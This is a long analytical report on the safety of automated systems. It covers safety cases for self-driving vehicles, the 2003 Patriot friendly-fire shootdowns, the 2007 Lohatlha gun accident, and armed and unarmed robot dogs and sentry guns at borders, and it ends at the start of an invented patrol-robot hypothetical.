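The main criticism of safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. Their purpose is to support a conclusion that the company has usually reached already, so its staff tend to look for evidence that agrees with it. Such evidence can be worth little. Suppose an engineer is 90 percent sure that a system is safe, and it then passes a test that a safe system would pass 99 percent of the time. The pass counts as favourable evidence in the safety case, however likely an unsafe system was to pass too. If an unsafe system would pass 90 percent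 of the time, the engineer should now be only about 91 percent sure that the system is safe. If an unsafe system would pass only 20 percent of the time, the engineer should be about 98 percent sure.

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who developed a way of analysing hazards through a system's control structure, argues that the usual diagrams make the bias worse. Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation, which shows the claims as a tree with the evidence at the bottom. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), the notation can help people spot missing evidence but offers little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. A tree can therefore look complete even if all its tests are easy to pass.

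Waymo writes its arguments in tables instead, and adds two columns to counter the bias. The writers use one to state the limits of the evidence and the other to record the alternatives and why they rejected them. Favarò and colleagues say that the writers are independent of the teams whose methods they describe, and that another independent reviewer checks the result. The columns should help, because people who have to write down an objection are less likely to overlook it. But everyone involved works for Waymo, and a writer can fill the columns with weak objections that are easy to dismiss. Outsiders can't tell how serious the objections are, because the company has not published the completed columns.

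### Who checks the argument

Independent assessment, the obvious remedy, also failed on the Nimrod. The Ministry of Defence had hired QinetiQ as an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that the company supported BAE Systems' work without checking it properly.

Waymo and Aurora have both paid outside firms to review their safety cases. In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had audited how it manages its safety case. The auditors read policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that Waymo followed an industry guide and an international standard. That same month, Waymo was finishing its repair of the school bus fault. Waymo could pass the audit despite the fault because the auditors were checking whether the company had a sound process and followed it, which they can do without testing how a car behaves beside a bus.

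Edge Case, a safety consultancy, went further with Aurora in 2026. Over three months, it examined the structure of the entire safety case and checked the evidence for a sample of claims that it chose itself. It found the safety case well structured and actively maintained. Sampling is a reasonable way to judge the general quality of the work, but it can easily miss a single bad claim. If assessors check 50 of 500 claims, they have only a 10 percent chance of checking any particular one. If 25 of the 500 are badly supported, they have a better than 90 percent chance of checking at least one of those.

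Aurora paid for the review, and its chief executive sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case says he has no part in choosing projects or influencing reports. That reduces the conflict of interest, but Edge Case still has a reason to keep a client happy. An assessor chosen by a regulator would have less reason to please the company.

A company may leave a problem unfixed even after a thorough assessor finds it. If Aurora's truck fails to meet a safety requirement, the company's Safety Review Board can order a fix or accept the risk. Some discretion is unavoidable because no vehicle is free of risk. But the board consists of Aurora's senior leaders, who also have reasons to launch on time.

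Beuse and Lieu argue against making safety cases compulsory, because companies would then write them to satisfy the authorities and stop using them to examine their own work. Haddon-Cave's findings on the Nimrod support their worry about box-ticking. The findings give less support for keeping safety cases voluntary, because he blamed both the people who did the work and those who checked it, and a voluntary safety case may not be checked by anyone outside the company. International rules already require a safety argument before an automated vehicle is approved, according to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025).

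### Checking the claims after release

A safety case is partly a prediction, so a company can compare it with what happens on the road. Engineers attach measurements called safety performance indicators to its claims and set a limit for each. If an indicator passes its limit, they have to find out whether the claim is still true. Crashes are the most direct indicator, but people may be hurt before engineers learn of the problem. Aurora also tracks hard braking. One hard stop may mean that the truck avoided a crash, but a rising rate suggests that something has changed.

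The limits are difficult to set. Suppose a fleet brakes hard 10 times a week on average. By chance, it will do so 16 times or more in about 5 percent of weeks. If a company tracks 50 indicators like this one and sets each limit at that level, it will get two or three false alarms a week on average, and its staff may learn to ignore them. If it sets the limits much higher, it will take longer to notice a real problem.

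For some claims the limit is obvious. A driverless car should never pass a school bus with its stop arm out, so a single case shows that something is wrong. Counting these cases is harder, because a car that doesn't recognise the stop arm won't record the violation. The company then needs data from outside the car, such as footage from the cameras on Austin's school buses.

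## Air-defence guns and missiles that killed their own side

The best-documented deaths from automated weapons come from air defence, where some attacks arrive too fast for people to direct every step of the response. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missiles shot down two friendly jets and killed both crews, three people in all. In 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers on a training range, and early reports raised the possibility of a software fault.

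### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. The radar tracks an object, and software classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's signals). In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, so it fits the American directive's definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

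In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with Patriot as an engineering psychologist, most recently at the US Army Research Laboratory. He traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley calls its rules "brittle", meaning that they work badly in unusual or ambiguous situations.

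When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles left people too little time to control each step. In 1992 Hawley wrote an unpublished paper about the dangers of relying on automation in air defence.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

At 2:48 am local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq and had just begun its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet (5,500 metres), killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

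The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They checked for an electronic reply identifying it as friendly, got none, and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

Identification friend or foe, or IFF, works by sending a signal to an aircraft, whose equipment replies automatically. A correct reply shows that the aircraft is friendly, but a friendly aircraft may fail to reply because its equipment is broken or its codes do not match the sender's. Patriot's software nevertheless treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a missile. Other signs included the object's flight profile. The criteria for this were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower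 and based on the known threat from Iraq.

Several safeguards could have prevented the launch:

| Safeguard | Why it did not work |
|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF (Mode 4) | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado's had a fault, probably in its power supply |
| Unencrypted IFF (Mode 1) | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Cockpit warning | Some power failures did not trigger it, so the airmen did not know to use the procedure for a failed IFF |
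| Wider view of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through another battery |
| Flight route | The procedures did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were and could fire |
| The Patriot crew's judgement | They had about a minute to decide, and their training had not focused on false alarms |

The board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor. The codes would have helped only if the Tornado could still reply in that mode, and a power failure might have disabled both modes. The published summary does not show whether Mode 1 still worked on the aircraft.

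The board also found that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the Tornado had been a missile, waiting could have killed the crew. The American investigation found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado was destroyed, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that people could check again before anything fired. They left the automatic mode on, so only the standby setting now kept the system from firing at whatever it classified as a ballistic missile.

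On 2 April the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor turned on its own seeker to find the target. It found a US Navy F/A-18C near Karbala instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, aged 30. UPI (2003) reported that White had listed avoiding Patriot missiles among his top concerns in his last email home.

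US Central Command's public summary differs from this account. It concluded that two batteries had misidentified White's jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but it gave no more detail, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The two accounts may be compatible. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that when Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false missile track. White's jet could therefore have caused the software to report a missile that didn't exist.

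If Hawley is right, nobody decided to fire at that moment, because the same action that prepared the launchers also released the missile. That is a dangerous way to design a control. An Army board still recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, reasoning that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. He had been warning about the automatic mode for a decade, so he may be inclined to blame the design more than individual mistakes. The public summary does not say which procedures the soldiers violated, so outsiders can't judge how much the violations mattered.

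Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004). White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers personally responsible.

### Why the crews believed the display

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. This would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

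At that ratio, even a label that is very rarely wrong can be a poor reason to fire. Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft about once in 20,000 sorties, but these mistakes made up two of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2 percent. How much an operator should trust the label therefore depends on how many friendly and hostile objects are in the sky, which can change from one war to the next even if the software stays the same.

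The labels were also wrong on occasions other than the two shootdowns. Robert Riggs, a television reporter, described operators seeing missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled as ballistic missiles, according to a 2004 article in the AI Incident Database. He said a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, once ran into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!"

Hawley thinks the Army became complacent after the 1991 war and trusted the automatic mode too much. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training, which emphasised rote drills over critical thinking. The work also made it hard to stay alert. An Army general described it to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

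Uber's safety driver in Tempe had a similarly monotonous job, but she could have seen Elaine Herzberg by looking through the windscreen. Patriot's operators could not see the aircraft, and without a working IFF reply or a good link to other units, they had little except information from the same radar to check the software's label against.

Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have reduced the risk much, because they would still have had very little time and information. That doubt seems too strong for the Tornado, because even a short delay would probably have corrected the label. White might also have survived if the crew had known that "ready" meant "fire".

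Ding has a better case against how the Army developed the system. IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Operational tests had also shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army had not corrected this or covered it in operators' training.

### More control, and its limits

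After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get permission, so Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more missiles for Patriot to intercept, so the rule was never tested against a real one. Missing a real missile can be worse than shooting down an aircraft. In 1991 a timing error in Patriot's software contributed to its failure to intercept a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia.

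British commanders recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and modifying the Tornado so that every type of IFF failure triggered a cockpit warning. These are good remedies because they can reveal a broken transponder before a missile crew has to decide whether an aircraft that doesn't reply is hostile.

The US Army increased oversight of firing decisions and taught operators how to question the system's labels. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become much longer and that operators still changed jobs before they were truly proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the test script.

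The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley agrees that crews had trusted the automation too much, but he warns that a mass missile attack could overwhelm operators who supervise the system too closely.

People can also misread accurate data. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Ding notes that the display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work this out during combat by comparing successive altitude readings. More human control would have helped only if the display had also made the data easier to understand.

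### The gun at Lohatlha

On the morning of 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 at an army training centre at Lohatlha, South Africa. It was one of eight twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon GDF Mk V guns (also known as the GDF-005) standing in a row, 20 metres apart. The defence minister, Lekota, told parliament that the gun at the right-hand end jammed and technicians repaired it, but when it resumed firing, it swung left towards the other guns and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots (*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, 2007).

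Within days, the defence force was investigating whether a software fault had caused the accident, according to ITWeb. The published grounds for suspicion were weak. MountainRunner's blog post *Robot kills 9, injuries 14* quotes a claim that South Africa rushed weapons programmes in the 1990s and might have taken shortcuts in approving upgrades. That would be a good reason to examine the software, but it is not evidence that it failed.

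The gun had two firing modes. In electric mode, the barrels could move within limits set by a computer. In manual mode, the crew aimed the gun and clamped the barrels in place. Lekota said all eight guns were in manual mode, in which case no software should have been aiming them.

In January 2008 Lekota announced the findings of a military board of inquiry. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that a linkage had broken between the gun's "hand-motor actuator" selector and the gearbox that turned the gun from side to side. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board recommended redesigning the guns, and the army took them out of service during the inquiry. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the board and the police both ruled out software and human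 negligence as causes.

The sheared pins make a mechanical failure plausible, but they do not fully explain the accident. If ten guns had sheared pins and only one swung round, something else probably contributed. The announced findings also do not explain what turned the gun. The selector's name suggests that it switched between hand and motor drive. If the break left the motor connected, the motor could have turned the gun while the crew believed it was in manual mode, though something must still have started the motor. Recoil could also have turned the gun, because each barrel on a twin mount sits to one side of the pivot, but both explanations are speculative.

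Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, objected to the finding on negligence. He told Engelbrecht that the gun's end-stops, which limit how far it can turn, had apparently not been in place. He said they would have stopped the gun from swinging uncontrollably and cut off its electrical and hydraulic systems. If so, they could have saved the soldiers whether the original fault was mechanical or in the software. But Young was not part of the inquiry, and the announced findings do not cover whether the end-stops were in place.

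Even the number of shots is uncertain. IOL's *9 killed in army horror* reported that the gun had emptied two 250-round magazines. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) quoted Lekota as saying it fired 15 to 20 shots in an eighth of a second. That rate would be at least 7,200 rounds a minute from one barrel, far more than a gun of this type can fire. Engelbrecht says the gun fired eight shells in two seconds.

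The full report could resolve much of this, but the government did not publish it when the inquiry ended. According to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*, a later defence minister confirmed that the report was complete and cited the "sensitivity" of the incident, while an opposition party kept demanding the report's release.

The evidence still favours a mechanical failure by a wide margin. Engineers who investigated the gun reached that conclusion, and there appears to be no published evidence of a software fault. The explanation is not certain, because the defence force was investigating its own accident and outsiders can check only the conclusions it announced. Whether the fault was mechanical or in the software, the Lohatlha accident is weak evidence about autonomous weapons, since nothing suggests that the gun selected the soldiers as targets.

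### From a missile battery to a small robot

The Patriot shootdowns are more relevant to an armed robot on the ground. Its operator might also have to decide quickly, with little more to go on than a label on a screen. Most of the people the robot met would probably be harmless, so a large share of its warnings could be wrong even if its detector had a low false alarm rate. Civilians carry no IFF equipment, so the robot would have no electronic way to confirm that someone was harmless. If its controls worked like Patriot's in April 2003, an order to prepare the weapon could fire it.

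Patriot's crews saw a symbol on a radar display and could not have recognised a Tornado by its shape, but the operator of a robot with a camera can look at the person as well as the label. A clear picture might show that a supposed rifle is a walking stick, although darkness, distance or a poor connection could hide the difference.

The Patriot crews were also on a battlefield and believed that a missile was about to hit them or the troops they protected. A person walking towards a robot from 100 metres away takes more than a minute to reach it, and if the operator is somewhere else, waiting may put only the robot at risk. The operator would have much less time to decide if the person might be about to shoot someone nearby.

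## Robot dogs, rifles and sentry guns at borders

American border and immigration agencies have tested and bought unarmed four-legged robots. Armies have tested similar robots with rifles on their backs. South Korea and Israel have installed motorized guns with cameras on fixed mounts along their borders. There appears to be no public evidence that any border agency has sent a robot to patrol a border with a loaded gun.

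### Unarmed robots at the US border

In February 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced that it was testing robot dogs for use on the border with Mexico. The robots, made by the Philadelphia company Ghost Robotics, weigh about 100 pounds (45 kg) each. The announcement, *Robot Dogs Take Another Step Towards Deployment at the Border*, from the DHS Science and Technology Directorate, presents them as a way to help border agents monitor harsh terrain.

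The tests began in Lorton, Virginia, where engineers fitted the robots with cameras, sensors and radios and controlled them from a laptop or a handheld remote. Near El Paso, Texas, the robots climbed hills, ravines and rocks carrying 20 pounds (9 kg) of equipment, according to the full announcement, reposted by Soldier Systems. In a building laid out like a house, an operator drove them along hallways and up stairs to meet people who might be hostile. In the desert, they walked a simulated sentry round by themselves, day and night, turning at preset GPS points and returning to base. They also inspected the inside and underside of railway cars.

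When the DHS calls the desert mode "autonomous", it means only that software kept the robot upright and on its route. Nothing in the announcement suggests that software decided whom to follow or what to do about them. The announcement lists cameras and detectors for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, but no weapon.

The trials do not seem to have led to regular patrols. Nearly two years later, in December 2023, Axios' *Robo dogs and AI inspectors might be coming to the border* said the department was still working with Ghost Robotics to develop the robot.

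Unarmed robots can also be used against people. In 2024 the DHS presented NEO, a robot dog for use in raids. Fortune (2024) reports that its antennas overload a suspect's home network, which disables security cameras and other devices that rely on Wi-Fi.

The most recent buyer is Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people from inside the United States. In August 2026 it published plans to spend up to $2 million on Spot, a robot dog made by Boston Dynamics. By late September it had committed $1.3 million for four robots and their accessories, according to Scripps News' *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'*. That is about $325,000 per robot. The package includes cameras, radiation and gas sensors, and a five-foot (1.5-metre) arm. ICE says it will use the robots to investigate illegal tunnels at the south-west border and other dangerous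 places.

These robots are not armed either. An operator controls them from a distance, and WSB-TV's *ICE plans to spend $2 million on robot dogs* (2026) reports that they can open doors but cannot attack as a police dog can. ICE may also use them outside tunnels. One of its documents says the robot's arm will help agents see on top of closets and bunk beds, which suggests searches of places where people live. ICE has not said where it will use the robots or how it will train its agents.

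### Rifles on robot dogs

The armed versions differ mainly in how much of the aiming they leave to software. Most public information about this comes from the companies that sell them.

| Robot and weapon | Where it appeared | Who finds the target and aims | Who fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPUR, a 6.5 mm rifle on a Ghost Robotics machine | Trade show, October 2021 | Operator | Operator |
| SENTRY rifle mount on a Ghost Robotics machine | US Marine special operations, 2024 | Software detects people and locks on | Operator, according to the maker; one report describes an automatic mode |
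| Rifle turret marked "Lone Wolf" on a Ghost Robotics machine | US Army tests, 2024 | Not disclosed; the turret reportedly uses AI | Not disclosed |
| Automatic rifle on a Chinese robot | Exercise in Cambodia, May 2024 | An operator steers the robot; aiming not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| CODiAQ, with interchangeable weapons on a Ghost Robotics machine | US special operations, 2026 | Software helps with targeting | Operator, according to the maker |

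SPUR, short for Special Purpose Unmanned Rifle, caused alarm when it appeared in Washington in October 2021, four months before the DHS announced its border trials with the same robot maker, Ghost Robotics. SWORD Defense (2021), which built the rifle module, said a trained service member had to operate it over an encrypted wireless link. The operator could load, fire and unload the rifle remotely. Ghost Robotics said the operator had full control of the weapon and that it had no autonomous functions, according to TWZ's *Robot Dogs Now Have Assault Rifles Mounted On Their Backs*.

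SWORD Defense also claimed precise fire at up to 1,200 metres, but published no test results. To hit within 25 centimetres of a target's centre at that range, the robot has to aim the rifle to within about a hundredth of a degree while standing on four jointed legs. The bullet would take roughly two seconds to arrive, and a walking person would move nearly three metres in that time. The claim may be true for a stationary target on a range, but it is poor evidence of how the weapon would perform in use.

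Delay also makes remote aiming difficult, which helps to explain why later designs use software to aim. If the video takes 0.3 seconds to reach the operator and the command to fire takes 0.2 seconds to get back, a person walking at 1.4 metres a second moves 70 centimetres in that time, more than the width of a body. Software on the robot has almost no such delay, so it can keep the rifle pointed at a moving person while the operator decides whether to shoot.

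The SENTRY mount appears to scan for drones, people and vehicles, lock on and alert the operator, who decides whether to fire, according to Eric Shell of Onyx Industries, which makes it. *Rifle-Armed Robot Dogs Now Being Tested By Marine Special Operators* (Altman and Parken, 2024) quotes him as saying that the operator could be "anywhere in the world". Shell said the Marines' special operations command had two of the robots and used them for tunnel work and guarding perimeters. The command replied that it was evaluating the robot and "not fielding this capability", and that his remarks might describe what the company was offering rather than what the Marines were doing.

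heise's *U.S. Marines test autonomous robot dog with weapon system* gives a different account of the same system. It reports a mode called "Assign and Forget" in which the robot can attack targets without a human's permission, though the Marines do not claim to have used it. If the mode exists, the same robot could be either semi-autonomous or autonomous under the Department of Defense's definitions, depending on a setting. Patriot batteries had a similar choice of modes, and leaving the automatic one on contributed to Nathan White's death in 2003. A policy that forbids a mode gives weaker protection than a design that lacks it.

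The US Army's tests are harder to assess. In September 2024 it took a Ghost Robotics machine with a rifle turret to a counter-drone exercise in Saudi Arabia, so news reports assumed that the robot's job was to shoot down drones. Military.com's correction to *Army Testing Robot Dogs Armed with Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rifles in Middle East* (2024) says the robot was not tested against drones and cites an Army spokesman who said it had fired at several static ground targets. Hitting a static target shows that the turret can aim, but not whether the software can tell a combatant from a bystander. The Aviationist's *Robot Dogs, UGVs and Apaches Downing Drones with Hellfires* (2024) says the degree of human control is unknown.

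China's army showed its own version in May 2024, during an exercise with Cambodia. A soldier told state television that the robot could "identify (the) enemy and strike the target", but the same video shows a remote operator controlling its movement, according to CNN (2024). Janes reports that there were two robots, one of about 15 kg for reconnaissance and one of about 50 kg, and that state television said the smaller one could plan its own routes. An operator watching through the robot's camera could identify the enemy, so the soldier's remark does not necessarily mean that software picks the targets.

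### The 2026 order

The largest publicly announced American order for armed robot dogs is a $6.5 million contract for 14 CODiAQ robots and 28 weapon modules, with training and two years of maintenance. The manufacturer, Skyborne Technologies (2026), announced it in May 2026. Special operations units and an unnamed foreign ally are to evaluate the robots. According to a Ukrainian report, Focus's *Армія США отримає перших бойових роботів-собак* (2026), the weapons include a 40 mm grenade launcher and a 12-gauge shotgun, and each robot weighs about 66 kg and runs for about two hours.

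The military granted the system a "limited safety release", which lets units begin operational tests and what Skyborne calls combat evaluations. Army testers in Maryland had checked "key system safety requirements", in the company's words. Its announcement does not list them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they cover mistakes in choosing targets or only hazards such as an accidental shot. According to Militarnyi's *U.S. Special Operations Forces to Test CODiAQ Assault Robot Dog*, the system is still at an early stage and may not meet every military requirement.

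The company says its targeting software works under human supervision, with an operator in the loop. In an earlier product announcement, it advertised that operators could be trained in days. A few days may be enough to learn the controls, but probably not to learn when to doubt the software's labels, which was the gap in the Patriot crews' training.

The government's programme manager expected the robots and live-fire training to reach the units in October 2026. There appears to be no public report that they did, so the public can confirm only a contract for CODiAQ. For El Salvador's armed robot dogs in Haiti, the only public evidence is a government video.

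### Guns that stay in one place

Unlike a walking robot, a sentry gun on a fixed mount doesn't fall over or run out of battery, and engineers can survey the ground in front of it in advance. This may be why sentry guns were used at borders before walking robots were.

South Korea's best-known sentry gun is the SGR-A1, which Samsung Techwin developed for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas and presented in 2006. It combines a machine gun with daylight and infrared cameras and software that distinguishes people from animals and other objects. Its published detection range was about 4 km by day, roughly the width of the zone, and about 2 km at night. It could challenge an intruder through a loudspeaker and check a spoken password. South Korea began testing the gun in the zone in 2010, but it is unclear how many the country has kept there.

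Accounts differ on whether the SGR-A1 can fire by itself. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2007 that it had an automatic mode, although a Samsung engineer said a human should make the final decision to shoot. In 2010 a company spokesman told Stars and Stripes that the robots could watch automatically but not fire automatically. Both accounts may be right if the prototype had the mode and the installed version did not, or if the spokesman meant only that the army kept the mode switched off. There is no public, independent test or technical description that would settle the question.

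The designers could use a simple target profile because nobody is supposed to be in most of the zone. Software that reliably detected a person would detect an intruder, without having to distinguish soldiers from civilians. But North Korean soldiers have crossed the zone to defect, and on camera, someone coming to surrender may look much like someone coming to shoot. The same profile would be useless on the US-Mexico border, where it would match residents, ranchers, hikers, migrants and border agents.

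Israel has heavy machine guns in armoured turrets along the Gaza fence. The arms company Rafael developed the system, known as Sentry Tech or, in Hebrew, "sees-shoots". Cameras and other sensors along the fence alert soldiers in a control room, who examine the image, then aim and fire the gun remotely. Defense News reported in 2007 that the army planned automated zones of fire about 1,500 metres deep, and that it eventually wanted the system to work without human intervention but would at first keep a person involved in the decision to fire. There is no good public evidence that Israel later removed the person.

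As far as is known, the guns at the Gaza border are remotely operated weapons with automated detection. By 2010, Israeli newspapers were reporting that soldiers had used them to kill people. A human decided to fire in those cases, so the deaths show that an army will shoot people at a border through a camera, but they are not evidence of software choosing targets. Too little is public to know how often the operators misidentified the people they saw.

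The system's dependence on its communications was a serious weakness. The New York Times reported that on 7 October 2023 Hamas used drones to drop explosives on the towers that linked the fence's cameras and guns to their operators, and that the soldiers could no longer see through the cameras or fire the guns. The guns did not fire by themselves when the link was lost, which is how a remotely operated weapon ought to fail, but the fence was left without a defence that the army had relied on. An army can respond by adding soldiers and backup links, or by letting the guns fire without an operator when the link is down. The second option is cheaper and could turn a remotely operated weapon into an autonomous one.

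### What a gun would add to a patrol

Agencies argue that patrol robots keep agents safer and extend their reach. Agents work in extreme heat, on rough ground and sometimes among armed smugglers, and a robot can go first into a tunnel or a dark building. ICE says this lets officers make better-informed decisions and sometimes resolve an incident without sending anyone in, according to NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026). This is a good argument for the robot, because if someone shoots at it, the agency loses some equipment, while an agent in the same place might die or shoot back.

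But the argument does not extend easily to a rifle. Police and border agents mostly justify shooting someone by the danger to themselves or others. An operator several kilometres away is in no danger, so only a threat to somebody else could justify the shot. Sending a robot therefore removes much of the need for a gun on a patrol. Soldiers clearing a defended tunnel are different, because they intend to attack the people inside. TWZ's military case for arming the robots is that they could attack a threat at once where soldiers can't easily follow.

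Civil-liberties groups also worry about the unarmed robots. In response to the 2022 trials, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, said that agencies should not arm robots, "whether they be autonomous or remote controlled". EFF argued that each surveillance robot is a step toward armed ones, and was especially troubled that the company supplying the border robots had already shown a robot with a rifle.

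This argument is strong in part, because an agency that owns such robots could arm them quickly. Ghost Robotics designed the border robot to take many kinds of equipment, and the 20 pounds it carried in Texas is more than twice the weight of a loaded infantry rifle, although a motorised mount and a sight would add weight. Dallas police killed a man with a robot in 2016 without needing a purpose-built weapon. The prediction that an agency will arm its robot dogs has less support. More than four years after the trials, no armed robot dog appears to have patrolled the American border.

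Jacinta Gonzalez, campaign director of the Latino migrant rights group Mijente, made a broader objection, telling TRT World that the robots, which were unarmed, would "merely lead to more death and devastation" at the border. People trying to avoid the cameras could take more remote routes and die of heat or thirst, but the robots could also save lives by finding people who are lost. There seems to be no study of either effect for robot dogs, so her warning is plausible but unproven.

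TRT World also cites American Civil Liberties Union figures on deaths in high-speed Border Patrol chases, which rose from an average of 3.5 a year in the 2010s to 14 in 2020 and 21 in 2021. Human agents were driving in those chases, so the figures are not evidence about the new tool itself. They are a reason to doubt the agency's restraint, and critics can fairly ask why it would be more careful with a new tool.

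The dispute over Spot is more immediate because ICE makes arrests. Boston Dynamics told Scripps News that it is false to suggest the robots will support immigrant detentions or deportations. But when asked about the purchase, an ICE spokesperson said the agency wanted its officers to have the tools to "safely arrest and remove criminal illegal aliens", according to FedScoop's *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts*. The statement was about ICE's equipment in general, so it doesn't prove that Spot will take part in arrests. But it makes Boston Dynamics' assurance hard to rely on, because ICE will decide how to use the robots.

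### The makers' promise

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot companies published an open letter pledging not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and asked lawmakers to prohibit misuse. The letter did not object to weapons that governments already used for defence and law enforcement.

Ghost Robotics, whose machines carry most of the American weapons described above, did not sign the pledge. Jiren Parikh, its chief executive when the rifle debuted, had said that the company did not make the payloads and would not tell government customers how to use its robots.

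Unitree, a Chinese company, did sign the pledge. Its robots are by far the cheapest and most common: it sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, and its Go2 model costs $1,600, according to Martina (2026), in *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs*. Martina also reports that Chinese state television has shown an armed Unitree robot with soldiers on an exercise. Unitree says its robots are for civilian use, and ThePrint notes that it has denied supplying the Chinese army. The denial could be true, because an army can buy a robot from a dealer and bolt on a rifle, and no manufacturer could realistically check what happens to 18,000 robots a year. The pledge could therefore fail even if every company that signed it kept its word.

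Boston Dynamics has stronger terms for its customers. They forbid any attempt to weaponise the robots, and they require American police and public safety agencies to adopt and publish a policy on Spot before using it. Outsiders can easily check whether ICE publishes a policy before it uses the robots, but the ban on weaponising them is harder to enforce. The company did not answer when WBUR, the radio station whose report NHPR republished, asked what it would do if a customer broke its terms.

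Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told FedScoop that the ban would be almost worthless at the moment an agent misused a robot. The manufacturer has no override, so the people present would depend on the operator's restraint, and afterwards on courts and public pressure. His argument is persuasive for emergencies, but the ban could still matter over months, because an agency that wants repairs, parts and more robots has a reason to stay on good terms with its supplier. The ban therefore works better against a deliberate programme to arm the robots than against a single bad decision in the field. A company can also change its terms, so the letter's request for legislation may matter more than the promise it makes.

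### Whether an armed ground robot has killed anyone

There appears to be no verified report of an armed robot dog injuring or killing anyone. Focus mentions a Ukrainian soldier who said in spring 2026 that robot dogs had taken part in fighting near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine, but it found no video to confirm this, and the claim does not include a death. The OECD's *US Army Tests AI-Powered Armed Robot Dogs in Middle East* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the US Army's robot as a hazard, meaning that it could plausibly cause harm but had not yet done so.

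The finding is narrow, because Russia and Ukraine have both used remotely controlled wheeled or tracked robots armed with machine guns, and those may well have killed soldiers. Armies also have little reason to publicise an accident with a secret weapon, and battlefields rarely leave evidence of whether an operator or software chose the target.

Very few armed robot dogs exist, so a clean record would be weak evidence of their safety even if it were complete. If armies had used 20 of them around people for 100 hours each without a death, the calculation that gives 3/n for deaths per mile would show that those 2,000 hours are compatible with a death about every 670 hours, or every four weeks for a robot patrolling around the clock.

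## A worked hypothetical of an armed patrol robot killing a harmless person

In this invented case, a border agency has mounted a rifle on a four-legged robot and sends it to patrol a stretch of desert at night. The robot's software detects people, classifies each one as armed or unarmed, and alerts an officer at a station 40 km away. The rifle cannot fire until the officer approves.

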